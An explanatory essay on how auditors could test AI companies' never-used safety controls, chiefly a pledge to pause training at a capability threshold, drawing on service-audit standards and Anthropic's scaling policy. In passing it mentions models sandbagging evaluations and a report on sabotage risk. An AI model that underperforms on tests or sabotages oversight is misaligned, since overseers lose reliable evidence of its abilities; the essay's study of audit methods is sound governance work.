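# Auditing dormant AI safety controls: pause commitments and escalation triggers that have never fired

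## What a dormant control is and how auditors test controls

A dormant control is a safety measure that has never been used for real because the situation it exists for has not occurred. A ship's lifeboats are a dormant control until the ship is in trouble. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems rely on several dormant controls and describe them in safety frameworks, which are published policies on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a framework as of May 2025. Much of a framework governs routine events that leave records, such as the release of a new model. But a promise to stop training if a model turns out to be dangerous leaves no records until it applies, so until then an auditor has to judge it on other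 evidence.

Suppose that an AI company has adopted this rule:

> If an evaluation shows that a model in training has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, the evaluation lead tells the risk officer within 24 hours, the risk officer tells the board within 72 hours, and training stops until the board agrees that safeguards are adequate.

The rule is invented, but companies have made similar promises. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

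Auditors call the pause rule a control, meaning a policy, procedure or technical measure that a company adopts to reduce a risk. The capability threshold is the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The trigger is the condition that should activate the control, in this case a model crossing that threshold. A demand is an occasion when the trigger actually occurs. As far as anyone at the company knows, there has been no demand yet, so the control is dormant. It may still contain latent faults, which are defects that stay hidden until someone tests the control or needs it. For example, the contact list may still name a risk officer who left in March.

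### Design and operation

Checking such things is the job of internal audit, a function inside a company that examines its controls independently and reports to the board. The discipline dates from the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). The chief audit executive, who heads the function, proposes a plan of audits, and the board approves it. Reporting directly to the board matters a good deal for the pause rule because the people under audit, the evaluation lead and the risk officer, may well both answer to a chief executive whose product a pause would delay.

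In the Institute of Internal Auditors' *glossary comparison 2024 global internal audit standards to 2017 standards* (2024), "board" can also mean a committee to which the board has delegated some of its functions, such as an audit committee. The body that hears the auditor's findings may therefore not be the one that has to decide whether training resumes.

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether people did carry it out that way over some period, usually a year.

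An auditor can find flaws in the invented rule's design just by reading it. If the risk officer's 72 hours start only after the evaluation lead's 24 hours run out, the board may not hear of the crossing until four days after the evaluation. The rule also leaves unclear whether the training run continues in the meantime, and it names nobody to halt it.

Operation is harder. Take an ordinary control, say a monthly review of who has access to a company's models. After a year there are twelve reviews, and the auditor can pick four of them and check that each took place on time and that someone removed the accounts it flagged. The pause rule offers nothing to pick from. (Auditors of outsourced services have a set form of words for a control that had no occasion to operate.)

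Auditors gather evidence for either question in four ordinary ways. They ask people (inquiry), read documents and records (inspection), watch the work happen (observation), and redo the work independently to see whether the result is the same (reperformance). Homewood and colleagues' catalogue of sources for reviewers of AI companies has examples of all four: staff interviews, board minutes and escalation threads, walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a workflow from start to finish, and tests that the reviewer runs.

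These methods give uneven results when applied to the pause rule. Inspection turns up the policy and an organization chart, but no notice to the risk officer and no minutes recording a halt. There is no escalation to observe. The auditor can reperform the evaluation, but not a board decision that never took place. The auditor therefore has to rely heavily on inquiry, which is weak in this setting. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success. With a dormant control, people can also be sincere about what they would do in an emergency and still be wrong.

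### The links in the chain

The pause rule works only if several steps happen in sequence, and each step can fail in its own way.

| Link | In the pause rule | A latent fault that could sit there |
|---|---|---|
| The condition arises | A model in training gains the dangerous capability | The threshold is too high, so real danger begins below it |
| Someone detects it | The evaluation team runs the right test and reads it correctly | Weak prompting makes the model look less able than it is |
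| Word reaches the right person | The evaluation lead tells the risk officer, who tells the board | The risk officer is on leave and has no deputy |
| That person has the authority to act | The board can order a halt | The company's bylaws leave the decision to the chief executive |
| The action happens | Engineers stop the training run | A copy of the run continues on other machines |
| Work resumes on stated terms | The board agrees that safeguards are adequate | Nobody has written down what "adequate" means |

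The more links a chain has, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and each of the five later links has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. These numbers are made up, and independence is probably a generous assumption. If a company is racing to finish a model before a competitor, that pressure will affect every link: how hard the evaluators look, how quickly the risk officer picks up the phone and how readily the board accepts the safeguards.

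However, some links in the chain are less dormant than others. The evaluation team tests every new model, so there is a record of how well it tests. Engineers stop training runs for routine reasons such as failed hardware, and an auditor can check how long that takes. Ordering a halt and refusing to lift it get no such routine use, and both require someone to use authority against the company's commercial interest. A favorable report on the pause rule could rest almost wholly on evidence about testing and stopping runs, and readers could not tell unless the auditor set out the evidence for each link.

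### Three histories that look the same

At the end of the year, the company tells its auditor that the pause rule was never needed. At least three different sets of events during the year would lead the company to say this.

An escalation log can be empty after three kinds of year. In a quiet year, no model crossed the threshold. In a year with a missed crossing, a model crossed it but nobody noticed, because the tests were too weak or the team tested a different version of the model. In a year with an explained-away crossing, somebody saw a result above the threshold but decided it did not count, perhaps because they thought the test was faulty or the threshold had always been too low, and nobody told the risk officer.

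To check whether a year without a reported threshold crossing really had none, the auditor has to test the models again. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an auditor with enough access can rerun the evaluation on those copies with better methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes something similar in the second of its four levels of audit, which takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors would reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test. An audit at this level would not find a missed crossing in an undisclosed training run because, as the paper acknowledges, it cannot detect such runs.

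If a team explained away a threshold crossing, any evidence of it would be in the paperwork. The auditor would look for discarded test results, repeat tests that began soon after a bad score, and changes to the threshold itself. Threshold changes are a concern because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, some frameworks don't specify the process for making them, and OpenAI's original 2023 framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Gomez and colleagues suggest, as one sample test, searching for releases that went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissent. The same search would work for training runs. The team's explanation is sometimes correct, since tests do go wrong and rerunning a broken one is part of the team's job. The auditor has to distinguish honest corrections from convenient ones months later, using records that the team itself wrote.

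This history also does the most damage to the company's account of itself. A situation arose that required the control to act, and it failed, so the control was not dormant.

### Four ways of testing without a demand

If nothing happened during the year that should have triggered the control, auditors can still learn something about it in four main ways. In design-only testing, they judge the control from its documents, owners and set-up, without seeing it operate. In a tabletop exercise, the responsible people talk through an invented emergency. A simulated trigger is an artificial signal that the tester feeds into the real process, such as a false over-threshold score in the evaluation results, to see whether the control responds. A readiness test checks that the people, access, authority and resources the control needs are in place now, such as whether the risk officer's phone is on and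 whether the engineer on duty has permission to halt the run.

The methods test different parts of a control. A readiness test can show that an engineer is able to stop training, but not whether the board would order it. In a tabletop exercise, the board considers that decision, but its members can say "we would stop" without giving anything up.

### What researchers have proposed for AI developers

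Proposals for auditing AI companies do cover escalation, but they are mostly designed for controls that leave records. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance, which includes escalation. Governance audits are the cheapest because they consist largely of interviews, document review and walkthroughs. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this approach with the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched. They also expect governance findings to go out of date slowly because decision-making authority seldom changes. That seems optimistic for a rule that depends on particular people being reachable. They note that Anthropic had doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025, a change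 that could disrupt reporting lines well before the next annual audit.

One of their sample tests shows the difficulty with dormant controls. To check a safety framework, the auditor looks for documented cases in which it halted or materially altered a decision about development or release. This is a good test of a framework with some history, but the pause rule would yield no cases, and the auditor could not tell whether the rule was weak or nothing had happened that year to trigger it. Their sample audit plan is more helpful. It sets aside 80 days for incident response, which it marks as an "untested capability", and the evidence to collect includes interviews, the results of tabletop exercises, and the technical means of rolling a model back.

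Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outside review. A compliance review establishes whether a company follows its own framework, while an adequacy review establishes whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to manage the risk. A company automatically complies with a dormant control of the form "if X happens, we will do Y" for as long as X does not happen. It can therefore comply perfectly with a pause rule that would fail the first time it was needed. The paper sensibly recommends if-then commitments over vague optional clauses because reviewers can measure them, though reviewers can start measuring only once the "if" has come true.

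The paper's illustrative checklist has a yes-or-no line for whether the company maintains an incident escalation protocol for the engineer on call. The answer would be "yes" even if nobody had opened the protocol since it was approved. The paper's "reviewer testing" category is much better suited to dormant controls. It includes tests of live infrastructure, such as incident-response run-throughs, which can produce evidence about a control that has never been needed. However, the paper classes these tests as technical sources with a high confidentiality rating, and only the "comprehensive" package, one of three it outlines for companies, uses technical sources. The "minimalist" package covers only interviews with senior executives and documents such as organization charts and board minutes. A company could therefore commission an outside review in good faith and learn almost nothing about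 whether its pause rule works.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at the second of their audit levels read escalation logs, release checklists and decision records, and interview staff to compare practice with policy. One sample finding is that the company followed its release gate, the set of checks a model must pass before launch, for a particular deployment. A release gate operates at every release, so auditors can always check whether the company followed it, but an empty escalation log is consistent with all three histories above. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining release gates and incident response in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as training runs and incidents. At their third level, which they consider very difficult today, auditors would review major decisions and safety exceptions as they happen, which would make a crossing much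 harder to explain away.

They disagree, at least in emphasis, with Gomez and colleagues about who can be trusted with the work. They think an internal audit function is not independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. Gomez and colleagues accept that outsiders may see internal audit as a company checking its own work, but they favor an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. This mixed arrangement is practical for a pause rule because insiders can run an unannounced drill on a live training system far more easily than a visiting firm can, and an outsider can vouch that the drill was fair.

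Actual practice lags behind this. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no audit function described in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's framework provided for independent audits of security controls. Anthropic's framework committed the company to a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to whether it had followed its main procedures. Outside pressure is growing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that risk processes are adequate. The index also cites an Illinois bill, SB 315, under which large developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

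The institute's survey, sent out in April 2026, also asked companies about emergencies, including whether they had tested a rapid global rollback of a model and held a full live drill within the past twelve months. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked every item. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. OpenAI described its response plans and cited a case from 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made the model excessively flattering. The institute cannot verify such answers and takes them as true. OpenAI's answer is the most informative because it describes a time when the company needed to roll back a model and did. But that update was already in public use, and users could see the fault. Stopping an unfinished model because of an internal test result would put much more strain on the links that depend on authority.

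## Service auditors' reports on controls that had no occasion to operate

A company that hands its payroll or customer data to an outside firm usually can't inspect that firm's controls, so it relies on a report by a service auditor, an independent accountant whom the outside firm hires. Many of these reports follow either ISAE 3402, an international standard for controls that affect customers' financial statements, or SOC 2, a scheme from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) that covers security and related matters such as availability and privacy. Service auditors regularly come across controls that nobody needed during the year, so they have had to work out how to report on them.

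Both schemes offer two types of report. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a type 2 report covers their design and operation over a period, usually six months or more. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers only the design of controls at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The pause rule fits neither scheme neatly because it has little to do with customers' accounts or data security. An auditor could still apply the same methods to it under ISAE 3000, the more general standard that ISAE 3402 builds on.

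### What the auditor must do and write

Hong Kong's edition of ISAE 3402, HKICPA's *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2010), matches the international text except for its references to a code of ethics. None of its 58 main paragraphs deals expressly with a control that never had occasion to operate, so the auditor must apply the general rules. In a type 2 engagement, the auditor must test every control needed to achieve the company's stated objectives. Asking people about a control is not enough, and good results from earlier years do not justify less testing. An auditor who can't obtain sufficient evidence must modify the opinion, for example by qualifying it or declining to give one.

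Under a strict reading of these rules, a company would lose its clean opinion whenever a necessary control went unused. There is a reasonable argument against this reading, because the opinion is about whether the company achieved its objectives during a past period. Suppose the objective is that no training continues above the danger threshold without adequate safeguards. If no model crossed the threshold, the company achieved the objective without using the pause rule. This argument works only if no model actually crossed the threshold, so the evidence for that claim is much more important than it first appears.

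The *Subject Index* of the AICPA's SOC 2 guide (2018) lists paragraphs on controls that did not operate during the period, both in the chapter on performing the examination and in the chapter on the auditor's opinion, where they fall under material deficiencies in operating effectiveness. The AICPA revised the guide in October 2022. According to Schellman's *A Breakdown of the Latest SOC 2 Guidance Revisions (October 2022)* (2023), a summary by an audit firm, the new edition covers how auditors should assess and present such controls, and how they should explain the possible effect on the opinion when an unused control matters to one of the company's commitments. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* notes that the revision separately covers periodic controls that last ran before the period began. An annual drill held a month before the period would be an example. The pause rule is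 harder to assess because it has no earlier operation to examine.

minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) shows the usual wording. minware sells software that analyzes the productivity of engineering teams, and the accounting firm CBIZ CPAs examined its security controls for the year to September 2025. For each control, the report sets out the company's description, the auditors' test and the result. The result is usually "No exceptions noted." For at least seven controls it is "Control did not operate", followed by a reason. No employee left, so nobody had to close a leaver's account. The company disposed of no equipment, so nobody had to wipe any. It recorded no security incidents, so the auditors could not test whether staff would document, assess and resolve one.

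In these cases the auditors generally read the policy to confirm that it called for the right action and looked for evidence that no occasion for the action had arisen.

minware still received a clean opinion. Just before the opinion is an emphasis-of-matter paragraph, which draws readers' attention to something without changing the auditor's conclusion. It explains that the "circumstances that warranted the operation" of some controls never arose, so the auditors did not test how well those controls worked. But it names only one criterion, on the disposal of equipment, and does not mention incident response. The auditors don't explain this choice. Perhaps they thought they had enough other evidence on incidents, including the record of a tabletop exercise, which they inspected and accepted. The opinion that follows is that the controls in the company's description operated effectively throughout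 the year. It makes no exception for the seven that did not operate at all.

Older guidance takes the backward-looking approach much further. *Service Organizations*, archived in a superseded version by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, gives a February 2002 interpretation for auditors who learn that a service company has not planned adequately for disaster recovery. If the company's systems processed data correctly during the period, the auditor did not have to report the gap, but could advise management to disclose it in a separate section on which the auditor would express no opinion. This makes sense if the report is only meant to assess the past year, since a missing recovery plan harms nobody in a year without a disaster. But by the same reasoning, an auditor would not have to report that an AI developer had no pause rule if no model crossed the threshold that year.

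### Testing the design of the pause rule

If a control has never run, the auditor can always test its design alone. Under HKICPA's standard, the auditor identifies the risks to each objective and judges whether the controls would give reasonable assurance of meeting that objective if people operated them as described. The standard suggests flowcharts, questionnaires and decision tables as aids. For the pause rule, this work has five steps, illustrated below with invented details.

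The auditor first marks each word in the rule that somebody would have to interpret under pressure. "Crossed" could mean one score above the line or a result that a second test confirms. "Training stops" might or might not cover fine-tuning, the later and cheaper stage in which developers adjust a model's behavior. "The board agrees" could mean a majority, a unanimous vote or the approval of a committee.

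Next, the auditor traces each link to a named owner and asks for the document that gives that person the duty or the power. An organization chart is not enough. If the company claims that its board can halt a training run, a bylaw or resolution should grant the board that power. The evaluation lead and the risk officer each need a deputy who knows they hold that role.

The third step is to inspect tools and permissions. The auditor checks the access list for the training machines to see who can stop a run, and checks whether the threshold in the evaluation software matches the one in the policy. HKICPA's standard allows evidence about the design and installation of an automated control to count as evidence of its operation, if the auditor is satisfied with related controls, such as those over changes to the software. If the evaluation software automatically alerts the risk officer to a high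 score, inspection can therefore support a conclusion about the operation of the alert, but not about the risk officer's call to the board.

Automating controls may make them only slightly less likely to fail, however. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024), which analyzed more than 400 reports that the firm issued in the UK between 2021 and 2023, argues that manual controls are more likely to fail because they accounted for 89 percent of the exceptions in tests of operation. But about 85 percent of all controls were manual in 2023.

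In the fourth step, the auditor tests the rule against one imagined event. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, one of three repeat tests puts a model above the threshold. The auditor visits each owner separately and asks what information they would have and what they would do next. The evaluation lead would run the test again before telling anyone, but the rule sets no time limit for repeat tests and does not specify whether the 24 hours have started. The risk officer would email the board secretary that weekend. The secretary points out that the bylaws require five days' notice of a board meeting. The board could therefore learn within the rule's time limit that the model had crossed the threshold, but have no power to act while training continued.

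Last, the auditor looks for conditions the rule misses by asking how else the company could learn that it had a dangerous model. An outside tester might find the capability, or an employee might stumble on it in ordinary use. The model might already have finished training, or its evaluation might be inconclusive or overdue. None of these would trigger the pause rule, which depends on an evaluation result for a model still in training.

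A few days of this work could find many faults, and it needs no access to the model. But it is much better at showing that a control would fail than that it would work. HKICPA's standard states that a suitable design does not, by itself, give assurance that the company achieved its objectives. The access list may show that the engineer on duty has permission to stop the run, yet the stop command might fail on some of the machines, which only a test would reveal. Documents also can't show whether people are willing to act. A risk officer can accept the duty in writing and still hesitate when a call to the board would hold up six months of work by several hundred colleagues.

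### Testing the claim that nothing happened

A statement from the company that the trigger did not occur is the easiest evidence to get and the least useful. In *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page from the compliance software company Strike Graph, Spieler advises customers seeking a type 1 report that they can upload a text file stating that no occurrence has been documented yet. This does little harm in a type 1 report, which makes no claim about how controls operated, but a type 2 report would then be relying on the company's own word.

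HKICPA's standard has auditors request a signed letter in which the company confirms that it has disclosed any cases it knows of where controls did not operate as described. This adds some assurance, but not much, because the letter covers only what the company knows. If a team has explained away a threshold crossing, the executives who sign may sincerely believe that there was none.

The stronger evidence comes from records, especially those that do not depend on the control being tested. minware's auditors inspected the list of employees to check that nobody had left the company. The company would keep that list whether or not it closed leavers' accounts on time, so a failure of the control would not have hidden a departure. For incident response, they inspected the list of security incidents, but that list depends on the control, which requires staff to document reported security issues.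 If staff had ignored a report, the control would have failed and the list would still have been empty.

Two more of the seven tests relied on weak evidence. One concerned changes to confidentiality agreements with business partners, and the evidence that there had been none came from asking the chief executive. The other is closer to the pause rule because it tested an escalation control, under which staff report control failures or deficiencies to management. The auditors recorded that they had checked for changes to the company's controls, found none and concluded that the escalation control had not operated. But controls can fail without being changed, so the stated evidence does not support the stated result. The wording may be a slip, since nearly the same sentence appears beside two controls that do concern changes.

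For the pause rule, the auditor should first define the event without reference to the escalation log, as a test score at or above the threshold in force on the day of the test. The auditor should then work out how many scores ought to exist. Suppose the computing logs show that the company saved 40 copies of its models during the year, and its policy calls for six tests on each copy. There should be 240 results. If the evaluation database contains 231, the auditor has nine to track down.

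Auditors have become stricter about this kind of completeness. According to KPMG, they now need evidence that a company's lists are complete and unfiltered, and a company that can't provide it may receive an exception. In minware's report, CBIZ's auditors say they inspect the source of the data and the query that produced it, compare the two, and look for odd gaps in sequence or timing.

Sampling suits a control that runs hundreds of times, where the auditor wants to know how often it fails. It works badly for the pause rule, because the auditor is looking for an event that may have happened only once. If one of the 240 results is above the threshold, a random sample of 25 has a 215/240 chance of missing it, or about 90 percent. The auditor should read all 240 results, which is not much work for a list of numbers.

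Scores alone will not reveal a crossing that somebody reported in conversation or filed under another name, so the search has to go further.

| Record | What to search for | How a crossing could escape the search |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Scores at or above the threshold, and scores just below it | The team deleted the result or never ran the test |
| Computing logs | Training runs with no matching evaluation | The run used machines outside the main system |
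| Incident tickets | Reports of surprising abilities, especially tickets that someone quickly closed or downgraded | Nobody opened a ticket |
| Messages among evaluators and managers | The name of the test or threshold, and talk of rerunning or discarding a result | People spoke in person, or the system had already deleted old messages |

Scores just below the threshold deserve attention because tests are noisy. If repeat runs typically differ by three points, a score one point under is weak evidence that the model is safe. The message search will turn up many innocent conversations, so the auditor needs to decide beforehand what would count as a crossing. Otherwise the auditor will be tempted to accept the team's explanation for each awkward result, as the risk officer might have been.

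The search can find a crossing that somebody explained away, but not one that the company's tests missed. Even an auditor who was certain that no crossing had occurred would know very little about whether the rule would work. This is a matter of arithmetic, and it comes up again with Deepwater Horizon's emergency shut-off.

### A finding the auditor could support

Suppose that the auditor recovers seven of the nine missing results from the logs of a crashed job and finds no sign of a crossing anywhere. The finding might read:

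> The design of the pause rule was not adequate on December 31. Nobody had authority to stop training before the board met, and the bylaws required five days' notice of a meeting. The rule did not cover a dangerous capability that an outsider discovered or that came to light after training. The company stated that no model crossed the threshold during the year and that the rule therefore did not operate. The auditors compared evaluation results with computing logs and searched incident tickets and staff messages. They examined 238 of the 240 results that should exist and found none at or above the threshold. The company could not produce the other two. The auditors did not repeat any evaluations, so they cannot rule out a crossing that the company's tests missed. They did not test whether staff would report a crossing on time or whether the board would stop training, and they express no opinion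 on either matter.

The two missing results belong in the finding even if they have an ordinary explanation. The strict rule for samples in HKICPA's standard would also be sensible here. It counts an item as a deviation if the auditor can't carry out the planned test, or a suitable alternative, on that item.

The company could fix every fault described in the first paragraph in about a month by changing its bylaws, giving someone the power to order a temporary halt, and widening the trigger. A second design-only test could then produce a favorable first paragraph, but the third paragraph would not change.

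### Whether "not tested" misleads anyone

Auditors can defend the usual practice as candid. minware's report lists the seven controls that did not operate and gives the reason for each. Its auditors also restrict the report to people who understand internal control and its limitations. Such readers should, on this argument, see "Control did not operate" beside incident response in the table of tests and draw the right conclusion. Auditors can also argue that they could hardly do more, because they can't cause a security incident in order to watch the response. This defence has considerable merit, since a report that omitted these controls would be much worse.

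But many readers don't get as far as the table. OneTrust, which sells compliance software, tells companies that prospective customers are most likely to jump to the section containing the auditor's opinion. KPMG has urged security chiefs to look beyond the compliance certificate, which suggests that some don't. Both firms have something to sell, and neither gives figures on how people read these reports, but their account is plausible for a buyer with dozens of suppliers to check. In minware's case, a buyer who read only the opinion and the paragraph above it would learn that the auditors had not tested the disposal of equipment, but not that they had been unable to test the response to a real incident.

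Readers who do reach the table tend to look for exceptions. KPMG describes a company that considered an exception in one of its access controls to be low risk, but whose customers and their auditors repeatedly asked for more evidence. "Control did not operate" is not an exception and is unlikely to prompt the same questions. A report can therefore look better because the auditor tested less. In KPMG's sample, 41 percent of type 1 reports had no exceptions, compared with 2 percent of type 2 reports. KPMG warns that this does not make those type 1 reports better, since auditors typically checked a single instance of each control at a single date.

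So the defence holds only if the reader is careful. It is also weaker for a pause rule than for the disposal of old laptops. Most service companies have dozens of controls that run every week, and a customer loses little if one or two sit idle. An auditor may be able to test thirty-nine of the forty controls in a safety framework, and the report would look almost complete, but the untested control might be the only one that can stop a dangerous training run. An auditor who wants hurried readers to know that a control was not tested should say so in the opinion itself, next to the word "effectively".

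## Anthropic's commitment to pause training, 2023–2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy included a promise to pause training, which the company withdrew in February 2026. The company's own account of those years describes one occasion when it introduced stricter safeguards, but none when it halted a training run. All versions of the policy are public, so an outsider can read the promise much as an auditor would have while it was in force.

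### The clause that would have stopped a run

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, and was the last to contain the promise to pause training. In it, Anthropic described the 2023 original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. At first, the company had to test its models every three months, with a sixfold buffer meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, saying the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

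Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. ASL-3 had a deployment standard to prevent misuse of a model and a security standard to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Section 6.2 covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately. The company could then use interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up. If no interim measures were good enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the danger was theft. It would also pause the training of any model with "comparable or greater capabilities" until the ASL-3 security standard was in place and was sufficient for that model.

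The pause applied mainly to the next model. Suppose a finished model, A, turns out to need ASL-3 security, which the security team can't deliver for three months. Model B is in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic could keep training B until it was as capable as A, but would then have to stop.

A footnote defined "comparable" as 1x or more in effective compute, which measures a model's performance by how much training compute a baseline model would have needed to match it. If model B performs as well as model A would have with twice the training compute, B is at 2x. Anthropic planned to calculate the figure from a weighted mix of subjects such as coding and science. An auditor would want to see the weights, because B could be well ahead of A in biology but still score below 1x overall if it was behind in coding.

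A second gap was that the figure described models in pretraining, but developers also improve models afterward by fine-tuning them and finding better ways to prompt them. Anthropic had no measure for these gains, so it used calendar time and called for a new assessment after six months of them. During those months, a model could become more dangerous without any change in the number the pause depended on.

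### Who would have decided

A model required ASL-3 security if it reached either of two thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Staff had to write a report arguing that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, since no single test score could settle the question. They had to map the likely threats, test the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of testing. Ideally they would finish within about a month of when a full assessment fell due.

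Under version 2.2, if they could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This was the best feature of the design because it covered inconclusive evaluations, which the invented rule does not.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, judged whether the case was convincing, whether safeguards were adequate and whether interim measures would be enough. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of one or the other. If they chose to go ahead, they did not need approval from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with both.

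The board in the invented rule can't meet in time. At Anthropic, the people with the power to halt training could have used it within minutes, but one of them was also responsible for the company's commercial success. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, expresses the same concern about the company's later stock market filing, which sets out who can pause a release. Sharma advises investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

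Interim measures might have made a pause unnecessary, depending on how one reads the clause. The clause required the ASL-3 security standard itself before training resumed, which seems to rule out a substitute. But the policy's example of an interim security measure was storing the weights on an isolated network that met the ASL-3 standard. If A's weights were on such a network, the chief executive could reasonably have argued that they were already protected to that standard, and the chief executive's reading would have prevailed. Anthropic also wrote that the stronger restrictions should rarely be necessary when interim measures were available.

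In another footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The promise to pause therefore already depended on other companies' actions in 2025, though few casual readers would have noticed.

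### May 2025: safeguards instead of a pause

The clause came closest to use in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 still placed every model at ASL-2 on May 14, so the change came between then and the end of the month. Anthropic (2026) explained that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them, so it put the relevant safeguards in place as a precaution.

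Biology shows why the risk was so hard to judge. The models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

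An auditor should count the May 2025 safeguards upgrade as a real use of part of the policy. The assessment, the decision and the upgrade each left documents, including a report on the safeguards that Anthropic published. Anthropic did not pause, apparently because the safeguards were ready when it needed them. The absence of a pause can also mean that another control acted first, which reflects much better on a company than missing a threshold crossing or explaining it away. Anthropic argues that the policy pushed it to build better safeguards, in particular software that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. If so, the prospect of a pause did some good even though no pause took place. An auditor could test this claim by looking for budgets, hiring plans and deadlines from before May 2025 that cite the policy.

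The auditor would also examine that month's change from version 2.1 to version 2.2, which only narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had access to the systems that handle model weights or could request it. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a successful trick for bypassing safeguards than from a theft, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. This argument is fair, but the standard was also the condition for continuing to train, and Anthropic relaxed it days before first having to meet it. An auditor would ask when the change was first proposed and whether the company could have met the old standard.

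Once the ASL-3 safeguards were active, section 6.2 had almost no remaining application, because it covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide. The next capability thresholds required ASL-4, which the company had not yet defined. Anthropic's general promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards still applied to models that reached those thresholds, and it had also promised to describe the ASL-4 safeguards before training any such model, but it had no procedure for a pause at that level.

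One of those later thresholds, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, shows how much such a limit can depend on a rough estimate. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, multiplying three factors: 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. It set the threshold at two years' growth in one year, which is 35², or 1,225, and rounded this to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true figure was 2, effective compute grew only about 23.5-fold a year and the threshold should have been about 550.

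On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower research threshold, the automation of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it released one for Opus 4.6 that day.

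Crossing the threshold would probably not have stopped training. The policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. The sabotage report made part of that case. The statement matters more as evidence about whether a crossing would be detected. A rule that treats doubt as a crossing works only if the people who apply it admit to being in doubt, and here they described growing difficulty in making the assessment but still concluded that the model was below the threshold. They may well have been right. An auditor would have wanted to know how much more subjective the assessment would have to become before they changed that conclusion.

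### Exercises and outside reviews

Version 2.2 contained a commitment headed "Readiness", in which Anthropic promised to write internal procedures for three kinds of emergency and to run exercises to ensure that it was ready for them. The three were "pausing training in response to reaching Capability Thresholds", a security incident involving model weights, and a severe vulnerability in a model already in use. Anthropic did not specify how often it would hold the exercises, whether the chief executive would take part, or whether anyone outside the company would see the results.

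Version 3.0, which replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, dropped this promise from its governance commitments, and version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, did not restore it. Anthropic had also stopped promising to pause, which would explain dropping the pause rehearsal but not the other two exercises, since thieves can still steal weights and users can still find ways around safeguards. The promise may survive in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers legal requirements such as California's SB 53, so an auditor should check there before concluding that the exercises have stopped. But when the Future of Life Institute asked about live drills in its 2026 survey, Anthropic referred it to published policies, and by then the scaling policy no longer promised any drills.

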